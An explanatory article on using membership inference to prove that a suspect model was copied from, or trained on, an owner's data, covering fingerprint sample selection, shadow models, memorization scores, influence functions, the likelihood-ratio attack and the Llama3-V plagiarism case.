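# Training samples as ownership fingerprints: using membership inference to link a model to its training data

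## What it means to use training samples as a fingerprint

A trained machine-learning model's predictions are usually slightly more confident and more often right on the examples it learned from than on new ones. Researchers first studied this difference as a privacy leak, but it can also serve as evidence in a dispute over ownership. A developer who suspects a rival of copying a model can query the rival's model with some of the examples used to train the original and check whether it responds as if it had trained on them. Although nobody added these examples to identify the model, they work as a fingerprint because training on them affects how the model responds to them, and a copy tends to respond similarly.

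A 2024 dispute roughly fits this description. On May 29, a three-person team, including two Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Critics soon noticed how closely it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University had built with the company ModelBest. The Tsinghua team had used unpublished scans, which it had annotated word by word, to train its model to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written on bamboo strips between 475 and 221 BC. Llama3-V could read the slips too, and it even made the same mistakes, according to the Tsinghua computer scientist Liu Zhiyuan, quoted in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reported that the two students conceded that their architecture was "very similar",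 apologized and said they had taken the model down.

The public accusation relied on matching abilities and errors, with no statistical test. A formal test starts from the same kind of private data. The owner picks a few training records in advance, queries the suspect model with them, and calculates how often a model with no connection to the owner would respond the same way.

### The basic terms, with numbers

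Suppose the owner trained a slip-reading model on 10,000 labeled images (the figures in this example are invented). Each image is a *member* of the training set, and any other image is a *non-member*. *Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behavior whether an example was in its training set. A tester with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with *white-box* access can also see the model's weights.

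For each image, the model returns a probability, or *confidence* value, for every character it can recognize. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. For a classifier, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.40 gives a loss of about 0.92. The tester can use the loss as a simple *membership score*, a number computed from the response to one example. A low loss is only a hint of membership, because any competent model will have a low loss on a common, clearly written character.

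*Shadow models* help with that problem. The tester trains these models on known random subsets of the data to see how a model responds to an image with and without that image in training. *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an ownership test for classifiers, used 100 shadow models, each trained on a random half of the data, so each record was in the training set of about 50. If the common character has an average loss of 0.05 across the models that trained on it and 0.06 across those that did not, it is useless as evidence. If a rare, damaged character has averages of 0.05 and 0.92, a loss of 0.07 from the suspect model is evidence that it trained on that character. Owners look for records like this and keep them secret as *fingerprint samples*.

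A low loss on one sample is still weak evidence, so the owner combines the results from several. The *null hypothesis* is that the suspect model is independent, meaning it was derived from neither the owner's model nor the owner's data. Suppose the test's threshold flags 10% of non-members as members. An independent model should then produce about two flags on 20 fingerprint samples. If the suspect model produces eight, the *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is about 0.0004. This calculation assumes that the results for the 20 samples are statistically independent of one another.

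That number is the probability that an innocent model would produce eight or more flags. It is easy to misread as the probability that the suspect is innocent, and Hu and colleagues describe their own p-value in nearly those words. If an owner tested 10,000 models, exactly one of which was a copy, about four innocent models would also produce eight or more flags. An accusation against any one model with that many flags would more likely be wrong than right.

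*False positive rate* has two meanings in this field. The rate for samples is the share of non-members flagged as members, which is 10% in the example. The rate for models is the share of independent models judged to be copies, which is 0.04% if the owner accuses every model that produces eight or more flags. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test for image generators, explicitly separates the two rates. It uses a nominal rate of one in 1,000 for individual images, which would give about five chance flags in an evidence set of 5,000, and then requires a p-value below one in a million before accusing a model.

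### Copied from my model, or trained on my data?

A positive result can support two different accusations. One is that the suspect is a *copied model*, whose developer took the original's weights or trained on its outputs. Training on another model's outputs is called *distillation*, or *model extraction* when an outsider does it through a public interface. The other accusation is that the suspect's developer trained on the owner's data. In the example with eight flags out of 20, the rival may have obtained the weight file, or somebody may have leaked the annotated scans and the rival trained a new model on them. Either could produce the same low losses on the same rare characters.

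In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) show the ambiguity in real models. They tested suspect models with ten of the owner's training images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. In the black-box version of the test, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model (one trained further after the theft), about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with a different architecture trained from scratch on the owner's data, and 0.675 for the independent control. The size of the p-value does not reliably distinguish the copy from the retrained model, because the order reversed on the related CIFAR100 images, with about 10⁻¹⁰ for the fine-tuned copy and 10⁻¹⁴ for the model trained from scratch.

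Maini and colleagues do not regard this as a fault. They count any use of the owner's private knowledge as theft, and they conclude that owners can show "their model (or dataset as a matter of fact) was stolen". Jiang and colleagues aim to support a narrower claim, that the suspect derives from the owner's model, and they exclude retraining from scratch from the threats they consider. Their procedure requires the suspect to show memorization of a private evidence set, and the owner's model to reconstruct that set much better than public reference models do. The second requirement does not involve the suspect, so if a rival obtained the evidence images and trained a new model on them, the test would presumably flag that model just as it would flag a stolen one. The inference from memorization to ownership therefore depends on the assumption that the images stayed secret, which the owner has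 to establish by other means.

In the Llama3-V case, the secrecy of the data was part of the evidence, since a second team had no obvious honest way to get unpublished scans. The shared mistakes are weaker evidence than they look, because two models trained on the same faulty labels could easily make the same errors. Stronger evidence comes from Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*, which reported that the two models had the same structure and the same configuration file. Shared training data would not explain the matching configuration file.

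Another way to separate the claims is to look for traces of a particular training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared two language models from the Pythia family, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They tested whether each model assigned higher probability to text that came later in the second model's training order. The second model showed a clear trend, while the first, which was trained on much the same text in a different order, showed almost none. Because a random training order is specific to one run, a trace of it is evidence of that run but hardly any evidence of the data used.

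*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* argues that *membership inference* alone cannot prove the data claim. The data's owner must also show that the false positive rate is low, which requires knowing how a model would have responded had it never trained on the data. If the model is a distilled copy, its developer may never have handled any of the owner's records. In that case, "trained on my data" is strictly false even though "copied from my model" is true.

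### Watermarks and adversarial examples

A *watermark* is a signal that the owner deliberately adds to a model, for instance by training it to give a fixed, odd answer to certain trigger inputs. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of machine-learning defenses, distinguishes watermarks, which require retraining, from fingerprints, which the owner can extract from a finished model. Watermarks can also reduce a model's quality, and fine-tuning can erase them. Some fingerprints use *adversarial examples*, inputs slightly altered so that the owner's model gives a wrong answer while independent models still give the right one. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in this approach. Inputs near a decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another, are distinctive, but fine-tuning can move the boundary past them. Inputs further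 from the boundary survive fine-tuning better but are less specific to one model. Training-sample fingerprints depend on memorization instead and need no altered inputs. The two approaches also differ on which models count as independent. Geng and colleagues class a model trained from scratch with a new random starting point as independent, but Maini and colleagues would call the same model stolen if its developer had used the owner's data.

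### What a fingerprint has to do

A usable fingerprint has to appear in copied models and be absent from independent ones. It has to survive whatever the copier does to the model afterwards, and checking it should take few queries and expose few private records.

Hu and colleagues checked the first two properties by training 50 owner's models and 50 independent models for each of four datasets. Their membership test flagged the owner's records about as often as fresh ones on the independent models, but clearly more often on the owner's models. This check assumes that everyone behaves honestly. Duddu and colleagues also consider a malicious suspect, who alters a stolen model to hide where it came from, and a malicious accuser, who tries to make an independent model look stolen. Loosening a test so that it catches more disguised copies generally makes false accusations easier. Fine-tuning a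 stolen model threatens the fingerprint much less than distillation, which discards the original weights.

The number of queries matters because the operator of a suspect model may notice an unusual stream of them and refuse to answer, or return random answers. When Hu and colleagues reran Maini and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, testing ten training records took 10,000 queries, because the test perturbs each image many times to find where the prediction changes. VeriDIP needed ten queries, one per record, and reached similar p-values.

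Proving ownership in public means publishing training records, which may describe real people, so the number of records needed matters. That number depends heavily on the model. To identify a distilled copy of an image classifier at a significance level of 0.01, Hu and colleagues had to expose 47 randomly chosen records, or only five chosen for their strong effect on the model. For a model trained on medical records and insurance claims, whose accuracy was almost the same on members and non-members, they needed 2,200 random records or 125 chosen ones. Jiang and colleagues use up to 5,000 images, and their verifier also needs white-box access, so in practice it would probably have to be a court or an agreed arbitrator.

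Hu and colleagues say that an owner can reuse one set of selected records for an unlimited number of checks. That seems right only while the records stay private. Once a public proof reveals them, other developers could innocently train on them, and anyone holding a copied model would know which records to target.

### From privacy attack to ownership test

Membership inference entered machine learning as an attack on privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) worried, for example, that someone who established that a patient's clinical record helped train a model for a particular disease might learn that the patient had the disease. They invented shadow models for the attack and used their outputs to train another model to classify records as in or out of the training data. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transaction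 records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. Its accuracy exceeded 70% on hospital discharge data from Texas.

In 2021, Maini and colleagues adapted membership inference to test who owns a model. The owner already knows which records were used for training and wants to find out whether a suspect model was derived from them. This is a much easier statistical problem, because an attacker must judge one person's record, while an owner can combine weak signals from many records. In a simplified theoretical setting with 50,000 training examples, they calculated that a guess about a single record would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while a test that pooled the records would almost never fail.

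Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced "membership fingerprint authentication", or MeFA, in *Your Model Trains on My Data?* to protect the training data itself. A year later, Hu and colleagues used membership inference to trace stolen models and added a search for especially revealing records. Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models don't produce confidence scores for class labels, so Jiang and colleagues add noise to a private image and measure how accurately the model can restore it.

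## Choosing the training samples with the most influence

Most training records make poor fingerprint samples because, like the common character in the earlier example, a model handles them well whether or not it trained on them. The owner needs records that a model gets right only if it trained on them. These records have high *influence*, which here means the change in a model's prediction on an example when the developer leaves that example out of training.

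### Why models memorize atypical examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the usual explanation for why models memorize some examples and not others. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many groups of similar examples. Photographs of birds, for instance, can be grouped by species and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a *long tail*. A training set will therefore contain only one example from some groups. If nothing else in the data reveals that example's label, a model can label it correctly only by memorizing it.

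Memorizing the only training example from a rare group may improve a model's accuracy. If the group makes up about one in *n* of all examples, where *n* is the size of the training set, more examples from it will probably appear later, and the memorized one will help the model with them, but if the group is far rarer, memorizing its one example has no real benefit. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so to get close to the best possible accuracy it has to memorize both kinds, along with some mislabeled examples.

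Feldman calculated how much an algorithm's error rate would rise if it didn't memorize training examples that are the only ones from their group. The calculation assumes a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the *i*-th most common group is proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are of this kind. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten classes.

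This is a simplified model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how well theoretical settings of this kind represent typical datasets. Experiments on real images provide more direct support. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated a *memorization score* for every training image in several standard collections:

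mem(*z*) = P(correct on *z*, if trained with *z*) − P(correct on *z*, if trained without *z*)

The probabilities refer to repeated training runs with different random starting points. A score near 1 means that models almost always get the image right if they trained on it and almost never if they didn't. About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, scored at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored at least 0.25. Memorization mattered much less for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which vary little and have many examples per class. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

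Mislabeled images contribute little to accuracy but can be good fingerprint samples. If the owner's annotators entered the wrong character for a bamboo slip, a model trained without the owner's data would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer with high confidence. The exception is a slip so ambiguous that other annotators would probably make the same mistake.

Memorization scores also show how little evidence a random record provides. Feldman proved that the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The medical-records model that Hu and colleagues tested was right on 88.31% of its training records and 86.87% of new ones, so a correct answer on a random record was less than 2% more likely if the model had trained on it. If models get a memorized record right 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 10% of the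 time when they have not, a correct answer is 9.5 times as likely from a model that trained on it.

### Ranking examples with shadow models

To find these records, Hu and colleagues take VeriDIP's 100 shadow models, each with its own random half of the data, and proceed in three steps:

1. Compute every model's loss on every record. For each record, average the losses of the models that trained with it, and separately those of the models that did not.
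2. Divide the averages to get the record's score: η(*z*) = loss without *z* / loss with *z*.
3. Rank all the records by η and keep the top *k* as fingerprint samples.

The distribution of η had a long tail in all four datasets that Hu and colleagues examined. A random draw would rarely include the records with the highest values, so the owner has to search for them.

By definition, η compares a model trained on the whole dataset with one trained on everything except *z*. Computing this directly takes at least one extra training run per record. Training shadow models on random halves of the dataset takes much less computation, because every model contributes to the estimate for every record, but it biases the estimates. For example, if the dataset contains two nearly identical images of one damaged character, leaving one out of the full dataset changes little because the other remains. With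 random halves, about half of the models that lack one image also lack the other, so each looks more influential than it is in the owner's real model. Feldman and Zhang compromised by training on random subsets containing 70% of the data. Larger subsets come closer to leaving out a single example, but each example is then missing from fewer models.

The ratio can also rank a sample too high when both of its losses are close to zero. Suppose models trained without a damaged character give the correct answer a probability of 0.10, and models trained with it give 0.95. The losses are 2.30 and 0.05, so η is 46. A clear character might have losses of 0.001 and 0.00001, so its η is 100. It ranks above the damaged character even though training on it raises the probability of the correct answer only from 0.999 to 0.99999.

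A tester could hardly use such a small change. If the suspect's interface rounds probabilities to three decimal places, it will return 0.999 or 1.000, and the owner's case will depend on the rounding. The ratio is also unstable when the loss in the denominator is tiny. If 49 of the 50 models trained with the clear character have a loss of 0.00001 and the other has 0.005, the average rises to about 0.00011 and η falls from 100 to about 9. An owner could avoid both problems by also requiring a minimum change in confidence.

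Ranking records by the ratio seems to have put useful ones at the top. Models were much less confident on the top-ranked record in Hu and colleagues' census data if they had not trained on it. For both of their image datasets, a handful of top-ranked images were enough to identify every type of copy they tried, even with a simple test based on raw loss.

### Memorization scores and influence functions

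Feldman and Zhang's score is a difference in how often models get an example right, so changes in confidence don't affect it unless they change the answer. The table compares the score with η for three invented images, assuming that every shadow model behaves like the average and that a model with 0.10 confidence in the correct answer chooses a different one.

| Image | Confidence without → with | Loss without → with | η | Memorization score |
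|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged character | 0.10 → 0.95 | 2.30 → 0.05 | 46 | 1 |
| Clear character | 0.999 → 0.99999 | 0.001 → 0.00001 | 100 | 0 |
| Unusual but readable character | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.01 | 60 | 0 |

The memorization score correctly rules out the clear character, but it also rules out the unusual one, whose jump in confidence from 0.55 to 0.99 would be useful if the suspect model returns probabilities. The memorization score is the better measure when the model returns only its best guess, because then the owner can use only the damaged character.

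Both measures require many training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of an example from a single trained model. Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, set out the version that applies to an example's effect on itself. Imagine giving *z* slightly more weight in training. The best weights for the model shift a little, and the loss on *z* changes at the rate

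I(*z*) = −∇L(*z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient, which measures how the loss on *z* responds to small changes in each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. The estimate is large if the loss on *z* is sensitive to weight changes that barely affect the average training loss. Removing *z* from *n* examples reduces its weight in the average loss by 1/*n*, so the predicted rise in its loss is the size of I(*z*) divided by *n*.

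For a model with ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so inverting it is impractical. Cohen and Giryes estimate the product H⁻¹∇L(*z*) by random sampling, without writing out the matrix. The calculation requires white-box access, but owners can use it to select samples because they have the weights of their own models. Cohen and Giryes used the score to decide whether an example was a member, and an owner testing a suspect model this way would need that model's weights.

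The shortcut has weaknesses as a way to choose fingerprint samples. Its derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, which is false for neural networks. It also extrapolates from a tiny change in a sample's weight to the sample's complete removal. In addition, a model may fit a memorized example so well that the example's gradient is almost zero, which can make its estimated influence tiny. Cohen and Giryes found that members' scores clustered in a narrow range near zero, while some non-members had extreme values. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first work to test Feldman's theory on language tasks, nevertheless used influence functions to measure memorization. An owner could use them to shortlist samples, then check the shortlist with shadow models.

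### Samples that affect different models alike

The suspect may have a different architecture or random starting point from the shadow models, so a high average influence is not enough. Liu and colleagues observed that part of the data has a similar influence on the predictions of different models. Their method, MeFA, uses membership inference to extract this part as the fingerprint and an authentication model to check the suspect's outputs for it. They tested MeFA on three datasets and seven types of model, and they report that it still works if the suspect's developer used only some of the protected data.

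This kind of consistency matters because η depends only on average losses. Suppose two images both have average losses of 2.30 without training and 0.05 with it, so η is 46 for each. For the first image, every model trained without it has a loss close to 2.30. For the second, half of those models have a loss of 4.55, and the other half happen to read the character correctly and have a loss of 0.05. Half of all innocent models would therefore respond to the second image as if they had trained on it.

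If only some of the models trained on an image memorize it, the owner can make the opposite error and miss a real case, because a rival's model with a different architecture may show no trace of the image. This matters less if the rival simply took the weights, because the owner can check how the original model responds. Similar influence across models is not enough, since a common character has almost no influence on any model. The best fingerprint samples have high losses on nearly all models trained without them and low losses on nearly all models trained with them. An owner can look for these samples by comparing the two sets of 50 losses, preferably from shadow models with several architectures.

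Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that such samples are common. On CIFAR-100, they found that ResNet50, a standard image classifier, memorized a very similar set of images to those memorized by three other architectures. The sets differed more when the architectures differed more in accuracy. A selection made with shadow models of one architecture should therefore work fairly well for another of similar accuracy, at least for image classifiers.

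### Are the most valuable samples the most exposed?

Owners could select samples more easily if the records that contribute most to accuracy were also the easiest to identify as members, because that contribution can be estimated with little compute. Wen, Backes and Zhang investigated this in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*. They measured a record's importance by its *Shapley value*, the average gain in accuracy from adding the record to different subsets of the other data. To avoid retraining a neural network for each subset, they used a simple nearest-neighbor classifier instead.

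The researchers then compared the 10,000 most important training images in CIFAR-10 with the 10,000 least important. Their attack altered each image in small steps until the model changed its answer, and treated images that needed larger changes as more likely to have been in the training set. At a sample-level false positive rate of 1%, it identified 10.2 times as many important images as unimportant ones. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio was 27.9.

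Important records were thus more exposed to this attack, but that does not make them good fingerprint samples. On average, they had a lower loss than unimportant records and lay further from the decision boundary. Wen and colleagues attribute the low loss to the records being more representative and easier to learn, like the clear, common character. Their attacks did not compare an image's score with its score from models trained without it, so an easy image could look like a member without being one. Wen and colleagues recognize that some non-members are easier than some members, and they improved three other attacks by adjusting each record's score for its importance. Their results still do not show how much a model's response to an important record depends on having trained on it, and a fingerprint needs that dependence.

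Memorized examples have some value for accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorization scores of at least 0.3, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random 32%. On CIFAR-100, they identified memorized training images that each strongly improved accuracy on at least one test image. Removing these images, of which there were at most 1,015, reduced accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all of the loss was on the 888 test images they had helped. Other memorized examples were outliers or had wrong labels, so ranking samples by their value for accuracy would discard some of the best fingerprint samples and keep many that are useless as fingerprints.

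### Making samples memorable

Owners can also alter records so that models memorize them. Wen and colleagues took 50 images and added 16 copies of each to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The importance of 45 of the originals rose, and the average increase across the 50 was 53%. Earlier researchers had used the same method to make chosen records easier to identify with a membership attack. The method works only if whoever plants the copies controls their labels, and someone who just posts photographs online does not.

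Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, designed MembershipTracker for people in that position, who also cannot train shadow models. Before publishing a photograph, the user blends it with a random pattern of colored stripes, weighting the photograph 70% and the stripes 30%. The user then adds a small amount of *Perlin noise*, a texture from computer graphics that makes the original content harder for a classifier to recognize, so the model has to rely more on the unusual stripes to fit the label.

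Chen and Pattabiraman measured the effect of each step on a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 25,000 images, of which each user supplied 25. At a 1% false positive rate for samples, a simple test based on loss identified 1.28% of unmarked training images. Blending in the stripes raised this to 16.44%, and adding the noise raised it to 57.8%. When the test averaged the loss over all 25 of a user's images, it identified every user whose images were in the training data. Averaging helps because a marked image that the model wasn't trained on sometimes has a low loss by chance, but the average over 25 such images is rarely low.

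The main claim, that a user needs to mark only 0.005% to 0.1% of the training data, applies to each user separately. In the largest experiment, 1,000 users each marked 125 ImageNet images, which is about 0.01% of the data per user but nearly 10% in total. The test identified all 1,000 users with no false alarms, both at 125 images each and at 63. With 32 images each, it identified more than 75% of users at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Marking reduced the ImageNet models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the smaller CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy fell by 1.39 points when 100 users marked a total of 10% of the data, and by 8.93 points when 500 users marked half of it.

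Such a mark is a watermark in the data, so it cannot help the owner of a finished model, and people can see it if they look closely. *VICTOR* (2025), which presents a method for protecting video datasets, also favors marking, arguing that methods using unmodified data have "low accuracy and poor robustness". That criticism applies less to a model's owner, who can train shadow models and pick the few records that work best.

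Marking, unlike selection, also gives the data owner a reference group. The stripes can take 11¹⁶ forms, about 46 quadrillion, so the owner can generate new marks that almost certainly appear in no training set and measure how the suspect model responds to them. Chen and Pattabiraman set their threshold this way, using 5,000 simulated users with random marks. In one experiment, the simulated users' photographs had all been in the training data, but the new marks still reduced the model's accuracy on them from over 99% to below 30%, and the test made no errors. An owner of unmarked data has no such reference group, because nobody can rerun the suspect model's training without the owner's records. This is presumably why *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* accepts membership inference as sound proof of training when it uses specially made "canary" data.

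### The cost of selection

The main obstacle for an owner of unmarked data is the amount of computation required. If training computation is proportional to the amount of data, training 100 shadow models on half the data each takes about as much computation as training the owner's model 50 times. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ImageNet models on 70% of the data each, equivalent to 1,400 full runs. They estimate that leaving out one example at a time would take millions of runs to get reasonably precise scores for 50,000 examples.

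Hu and colleagues could train 100 shadow models because their own models were small. One was a ResNet-18, a compact image classifier, trained on 17,500 small photographs. They leave to future work how to select samples with less computation and how many shadow models to use. For a large language model, even one more training run may be too expensive.

Using fewer shadow models makes the ranking noisier. With 50 models on each side, the standard error of a memorization score can be as high as 0.1, and with five on each side it can exceed 0.3. An owner who keeps the few highest-scoring records out of 10,000 will keep some that scored high only by chance. Scoring the chosen records again with a few new shadow models would reveal those with the most inflated scores.

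Shadow models have to start from weights that the candidate records never influenced. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained a CIFAR-100 network once on all the data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on each random subset. This made training 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full training. The shortcut failed because the frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those left out of the subset.

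An owner who used the secret data only in fine-tuning could save computation by starting every shadow model from the weights before fine-tuning and repeating only that stage, which is usually a small part of the total computation. Feldman and Zhang found similar results across architectures, which suggests that networks requiring less computation could also serve as shadow models if their accuracy is close to that of the owner's model.

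Du, Chen and colleagues, in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduce the number of models instead. They observe that leading attacks train hundreds of shadow models independently of the model under attack. They replace these with a small number of models trained to imitate that model closely. An owner has full access to the model, so the approach could work well for selecting samples. However, Du and colleagues developed it to judge membership, and an owner would still need enough models trained with and without each candidate record to rank the records reliably.

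## Measuring whether a model has seen a sample

After choosing fingerprint samples, the owner queries the suspect model with them and turns each response into a membership score. The choice of score depends largely on what access the model's operator allows. Some interfaces return a probability for every class, while others return only a label. The main score for image generators requires access to the model itself.

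### One loss threshold for every sample

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) analyzed the simplest score, the model's loss on the sample. The tester queries the model once per sample and flags the sample as a member if its loss is below a threshold. This requires black-box access and the correct label, but no shadow models.

To measure how well such a test works, Yeom and colleagues defined its *membership advantage* as the true positive rate (the share of members it flags) minus the false positive rate for samples. They then analyzed a version without a sharp cutoff. If the loss can never exceed some value *B*, the tester guesses "non-member" with probability loss/*B*. The higher the average loss on a group of samples, the fewer of them the tester flags, so

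advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / *B*

If the model returns only a label, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The tester then calls every correctly classified sample a member, and the test's advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. For the medical-records model that Hu and colleagues tested, that gap was 1.44 percentage points, so this test would barely beat guessing.

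A larger gap does not guarantee a useful test either. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25,000 images and applied the loss threshold to an equal mix of members and non-members. The test was right 60% of the time, but almost all of its reliable predictions were about non-members. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified no members.

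An owner needs a test that is reliable when it classifies a sample as a member. The loss threshold fails at this because it applies the same cutoff to easy and hard samples. Choosing hard fingerprint samples removes many of the easy images, which helps explain why Hu and colleagues could identify copies of their image classifiers using raw loss.

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge these tests. They compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. The two attacks have the same average accuracy, but only the first can support a confident claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

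### The likelihood ratio for a single sample

Their own method, the *likelihood-ratio attack* or LiRA, compares the suspect's response to a sample with the responses of other models to the same sample. It has four steps:

1. Train shadow models, each on a random half of the data.
2. Query each shadow model with the sample and convert its confidence *p* in the correct label to the *logit* scale: φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
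3. Fit one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the values from models trained with the sample, with mean μᵢₙ and standard deviation σᵢₙ. Fit another to the values from models trained without it, with mean μₒᵤₜ and standard deviation σₒᵤₜ.
4. Query the suspect model, convert its confidence to φ, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Written out, the score is

Λ = [exp(−(φ − μᵢₙ)² / 2σᵢₙ²) / σᵢₙ] ÷ [exp(−(φ − μₒᵤₜ)² / 2σₒᵤₜ²) / σₒᵤₜ]

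Raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, and losses are skewed, so a Gaussian fits neither well. The logit conversion maps 0.5 to 0, 0.95 to about 2.9 and 0.999 to about 6.9, and the resulting values from many models are roughly Gaussian.

The table shows how to calculate the score for the damaged character and the common character from the earlier slip-reading example, using invented means and standard deviations. The suspect model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.93 in both cases, a loss of 0.07.

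| | Damaged character | Common character |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with it (mean, standard deviation) | 2.9, 0.8 | 3.0, 0.8 |
| Models trained without it (mean, standard deviation) | −2.2, 1.2 | 2.8, 0.8 |
| Suspect's confidence on the logit scale | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Height of the "with" curve | 0.462 | 0.436 |
| Height of the "without" curve | 0.000116 | 0.481 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 4,000 | about 0.9 |

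A loss threshold would treat the two characters alike, but the likelihood ratio distinguishes them. The response to the damaged character is about 4,000 times as likely from a model that trained on it as from one that did not. The response to the common character is very slightly more likely from a model that did not train on it. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) gives the score as the logarithm of this ratio. The score is about 8.3 for the damaged character and −0.1 for the common one, where zero means no evidence either way.

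The standard deviations protect against an error that the loss ratio η, used earlier to rank samples, cannot detect. For the image that half of all innocent models happen to read correctly, the values from models trained without it cluster around −4.5 and 3.0, so the fitted Gaussian has a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 3.75. If the image has the same "with" curve as the damaged character, a confidence of 0.93 gives a ratio of about 6. This is higher than the correct ratio of about 2 because a single Gaussian fits two clusters badly, but it is much closer than 4,000.

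The theoretical justification for the method is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that finds the most true positives sets a threshold on the ratio of the model's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The lemma assumes that the tester knows these probabilities exactly for the whole model. Carlini and colleagues summarize the model with one number and estimate the probabilities with fitted curves, so their test is only approximately optimal.

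The Gaussians also extrapolate far beyond the data. Under the "without" curve, about one innocent model in 30,000 would be this confident about the damaged character. An owner with 50 such shadow models cannot check that figure by counting how many reach the suspect's confidence, because a count out of 50 cannot support a rate much below one in 50. The Gaussian avoids that limit by assuming that the curve's shape holds in the tail. If very confident innocent models are more common than the curve implies, the ratio of 4,000 is too high.

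On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold identified none. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%. Carlini and colleagues added the components one at a time to see where the improvement came from. Setting a separate threshold for each sample raised the true positive rate to 1.7%, and the logit scale and Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. The rest came from querying 18 mirrored and slightly shifted versions of each image, which helped because the model had also trained on such versions. Querying only the image and its mirror image achieved 7.5%.

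An *offline* version uses less compute. It trains only models without the sample and calculates how often such a model would be at least as confident as the suspect. The result is about 0.00003 for the damaged character and about 0.6 for the common one. This version identified 7.1% of members in the same test. It suits an attacker who does not know in advance which records to test.

LiRA needs the probability *p* of the correct label, and preferably the probabilities of all the other labels, because calculating 1 − *p* directly is numerically unstable when *p* is close to 1. Using more than 64 shadow models helped only a little. With fewer, estimating one standard deviation for all samples worked better than estimating a separate one for each. The shadow models did not have to match the suspect model exactly. Against a ResNet-34 classifier, using shadow models with a related architecture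 reduced the true positive rate from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong data augmentation (the random shifts and flips applied to training images) weakened the attack more than guessing the wrong architecture or training algorithm.

### How LiRA performs on well-trained models

The CIFAR-10 models in these experiments were far more confident on their training images than on new ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the test, again with 256 shadow models, but trained the models with standard measures against overfitting. These included more varied image alterations and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The researchers then kept these measures and also started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

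| Training method | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from an ImageNet network | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.5% |

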